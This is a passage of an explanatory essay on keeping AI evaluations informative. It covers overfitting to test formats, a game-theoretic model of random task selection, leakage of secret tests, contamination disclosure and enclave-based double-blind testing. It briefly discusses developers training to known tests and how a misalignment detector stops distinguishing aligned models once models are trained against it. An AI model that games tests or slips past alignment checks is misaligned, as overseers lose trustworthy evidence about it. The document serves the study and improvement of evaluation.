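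| All questions in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% | 34.2% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice scores by 5.5 points but did not raise scores on open questions, a small example of correction overfitting. Converting 30% of the questions produced well over half of the gain in questions solved in all four formats. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

But the test used the same four formats as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model could handle a new format. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of reasoning tasks, full multi-format training added only 0.1 to 1.2 points, and plain multiple-choice training did better on everything except open questions. The best version of GLM4-9B solved only about 20% of the questions in all four formats, while a larger model in the same family solved 26.0% without any of this training.

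The experiment was about knowledge, but developers could apply the same idea to behaviour. For the invented chatbot, they could present each false claim as a flat assertion, a leading question and a forwarded document. They would also need to keep some form of pressure out of training, such as an argument over several turns, to test whether the correction also works on forms the model wasn't trained on.

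### Drawing the test at random

Whatever training method developers use, they need a test that the training hasn't been shaped around. Keeping the questions secret isn't enough if developers know which tasks the questions cover, because a developer who wants a high score can train for those tasks and neglect the rest. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game in which an evaluator announces how they will choose and score tasks, a developer builds a model, and the evaluator then chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

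Suppose ten tasks matter equally, and the model scores 40% on each. The developer has ten days for training. The first day on a task adds 30 points, and each of the next four adds 5. If the evaluator announces that the test will consist of two particular tasks, the developer spends five days on each. The model then scores 90% on the test but still 40% on the other eight tasks, so its average over all ten is 50%. If the evaluator instead announces that the test will be one task drawn at random, the same training gives an expected score of only 50%, so the developer does better to spend one day on each task. That raises both the expected test score and the average over all ten tasks to 70%.

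The main theorem covers cases where the developer's expectations are less accurate. Let μ(f) be the importance of task f, π(f) the developer's estimate of how likely the evaluator is to draw it, and B the largest difference between any two models on a single task. Then

loss to society ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π)

The loss is the gap in importance-weighted performance between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |μ(f) − π(f)| over all tasks. It is 0 if the developer's expectations match the tasks' importance and 1 if they don't overlap. In the example, B is 50 points. If the developer thinks five of the tasks have a 12% chance each and the other five 8%, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 20 points. The actual loss is zero, because a first day on any task is still worth more than a second day on another. No loss can exceed B, so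 the theorem gives no information once TV reaches 0.25.

The evaluator doesn't need to have all ten tasks, as long as the developer believes any of them might come up. The method can therefore encourage work on problems the evaluator has never thought of. By contrast, Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome if the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters. However, the method's incentive depends on the developer's uncertainty. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator has only two tasks will train for those two.

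### How the secret leaks

Repeated testing makes that guess easier. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, the developer has seen m = kt of them. For a developer whose expectations were right at the start, and with N possible tasks, the bound becomes

loss to society ≤ 4B · m / (m + N)

With 1,000 possible tasks and two per round, the loss after ten rounds is at most about 4 points if B is 50. With only ten possible tasks, secrecy soon stops working. Suppose the evaluator has two of the ten and uses both every round. In the paper's model of learning, the developer starts with a count of one for each of the ten tasks and adds one each time a task appears. After six rounds, the developer expects each of the two familiar tasks with probability 7/22 and each of the other eight with probability 1/22. A second day on a familiar task then adds 7/22 × 5, or about 1.6 points, to the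 expected score, while a first day on an unfamiliar one adds 1/22 × 30, or about 1.4 points. The developer therefore drops the eight unfamiliar tasks.

Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, because the variance of a score based on k tasks is roughly proportional to 1/k. It works better to keep adding tasks that the test has missed. Evaluators can find these through incident reports and audits of the test's coverage. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss then shrinks over time to a remainder that depends on how well the added tasks match what matters.

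They illustrated this with results from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They extracted eight underlying skills from the results and built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which used only four of the skills. A simulated developer then divided a fixed budget among the skills. When the evaluator published the tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks the evaluator used. When the evaluator drew tasks at random instead, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds, misalignment kept growing if the evaluator never added missing tasks, but peaked and then fell if the evaluator did add them. The researchers trained no real models, so the experiment shows how the theory behaves on realistic data but doesn't show how companies respond.

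Another simulation shows how a private test can mislead. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market of AI companies and customers. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. For example, the private version of a clinical benchmark that mainly measured knowledge gave more credit for reasoning. The simulated models were stronger in reasoning, so their scores rose although they were no better for customers. The researchers built this mismatch into the simulation, and the pattern disappeared without it. The practical lesson is to check that a private test measures the same thing as the public one it replaces.

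### A procedure for using tests

Developers can use a test to train a model, to choose between versions or to check the final one, and each use affects the test differently. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* gives the example of a team whose ideas for training an aligned model fail 90% of the time. If 90% of the aligned models pass a test and 90% of the others fail it, half of the models that pass are aligned, compared with a tenth of all the models. This works only if the models weren't trained on the test. The post compares the test to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. If a poster announces the phrase in advance, people can look it up, and passing no longer shows that they speak French.

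The benefit is small when the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned, by the post's own account. Trying many versions also makes a test less informative, as the 150 useless corrections showed. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that developers already train on many imperfect measures of alignment, so the practical decision is which ones to keep out of training.

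The evidence so far supports a procedure like this:

1. Before training, have different people write three sets of cases: one for training, one for choosing between versions and one for the final check. A random split of one pool isn't enough, as the MuSR experiment showed.
2. Let developers read everything in the training set. For the selection set, give them only overall scores and limit the number of runs, if necessary with a reusable holdout.
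3. Record every use of a test: the version, the software around it, what the developers saw and what they decided as a result.
4. Run the final check on the original model and the chosen version, using a judge that took no part in training. Decide beforehand how large a gain would count as success.
5. If the result leads to another change, move those cases into the training or selection set and have new people write the next final check.
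6. Publish the record with the score, including any overlap between the tests and the training data.

No study here tested the whole procedure, and it is expensive. For the invented chatbot, each failed check would require another 500 prompts.

The separate judge in step 4 is also useful earlier. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded answers to unfamiliar scenarios every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and looked for a growing gap between their scores. If developers use that gap to decide when to stop training, the stronger judge becomes part of the selection process, so the final check needs a different judge.

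### What developers disclose

Outsiders can interpret a score only if they know how the model might have encountered the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways this can happen. A model may have trained on the question itself, on the material its author used, on later reports that reveal the answer, or on many questions with the same pattern. It may also find the answer during the test, for example online. Keeping a test private prevents only the first of these.

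One proposal is to attach a short form to each score. The form covers the groups of cases tested, the software and number of attempts, the controls for each of the five routes, and whether others can generate fresh questions. Developers can enter "unknown" for anything nobody checked. An audit of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports found that only 13% fully described the software and attempts, and none addressed all five routes. These percentages are approximate because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed before an author settled the differences. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a related reporting system, still records contamination controls only as free text.

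Developers are also inconsistent about disclosing ordinary overlap between training and test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that nine of 30 developers gave enough information about overlap for their main model, four by releasing the training data and five by publishing an analysis. The paper uses GPT-4 to show why disclosure matters. The model solved all ten programming problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set, although OpenAI had reported no contamination.

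Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined 41 releases of models with public weights and found that none fully met their criterion for reporting overlap. This result can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' count of nine, because Islam and Zaman required reported figures for all the relevant tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues accepted open training data as sufficient. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on many kinds of disclosure, also identifies overlap as a weak point. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

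The reliability of an overlap figure depends on the search method. As the Olmo 3 experiments showed, filters that look for matching text miss nearly all reworded equivalents, so a reported overlap of zero may be very weak evidence that there is none. For a correction, developers should also disclose how they made the fine-tuning data, including whether they modelled it on the scenarios in the safety test, even if no sentences match.

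### Secrecy and repair

Secret tests are hard for outsiders to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that unless a trusted third party sees the questions, everyone has to rely on one organisation's view of their quality. This is a serious objection, because engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified only when they could read the problems and their tests. Evaluators can show a secret test to independent reviewers, publish a sample of it, and release the whole test once they retire it.

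*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a commercial model without revealing the questions to the company that runs it. The method uses a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint and approve the code, then send in the encrypted model and questions. The enclave releases only the agreed results. In a pilot, the evaluation institute AVERI used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark.

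The pilot still required trust in Google. The model ran on Google's cloud, a Google service verified the enclave, and some of Google's code was not open to inspection. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Better engineering could close these gaps, but an enclave only keeps the questions from the developer and doesn't help the public judge whether the questions are good.

A score on a secret test also doesn't show the developer what to fix. A company that learns only that its chatbot gave in on 33% of secret prompts can't tell whether the problem lies in medical questions, long conversations or one misleading phrase. It may respond with more of the same training. If the evaluator shares the failed conversations, the developer can find the cause, but those conversations then become a known test. Similar conversations do too, since the developer will probably write some for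 training.

Evaluators can reduce the conflict by releasing some failures and a description of the pattern while holding back the rest. Suppose the chatbot gives in on 50 prompts in which the user cites a document. The evaluator could release ten of them, and the developer could train on many kinds of document, then compare the old and new versions on the other 40. But if the same people wrote all 50, a high score on the 40 may only mean that the model has learned how those people write. Passing the old prompts may no longer show that the fault is fixed, but they are still worth running after every update because a new failure can show that it has returned.
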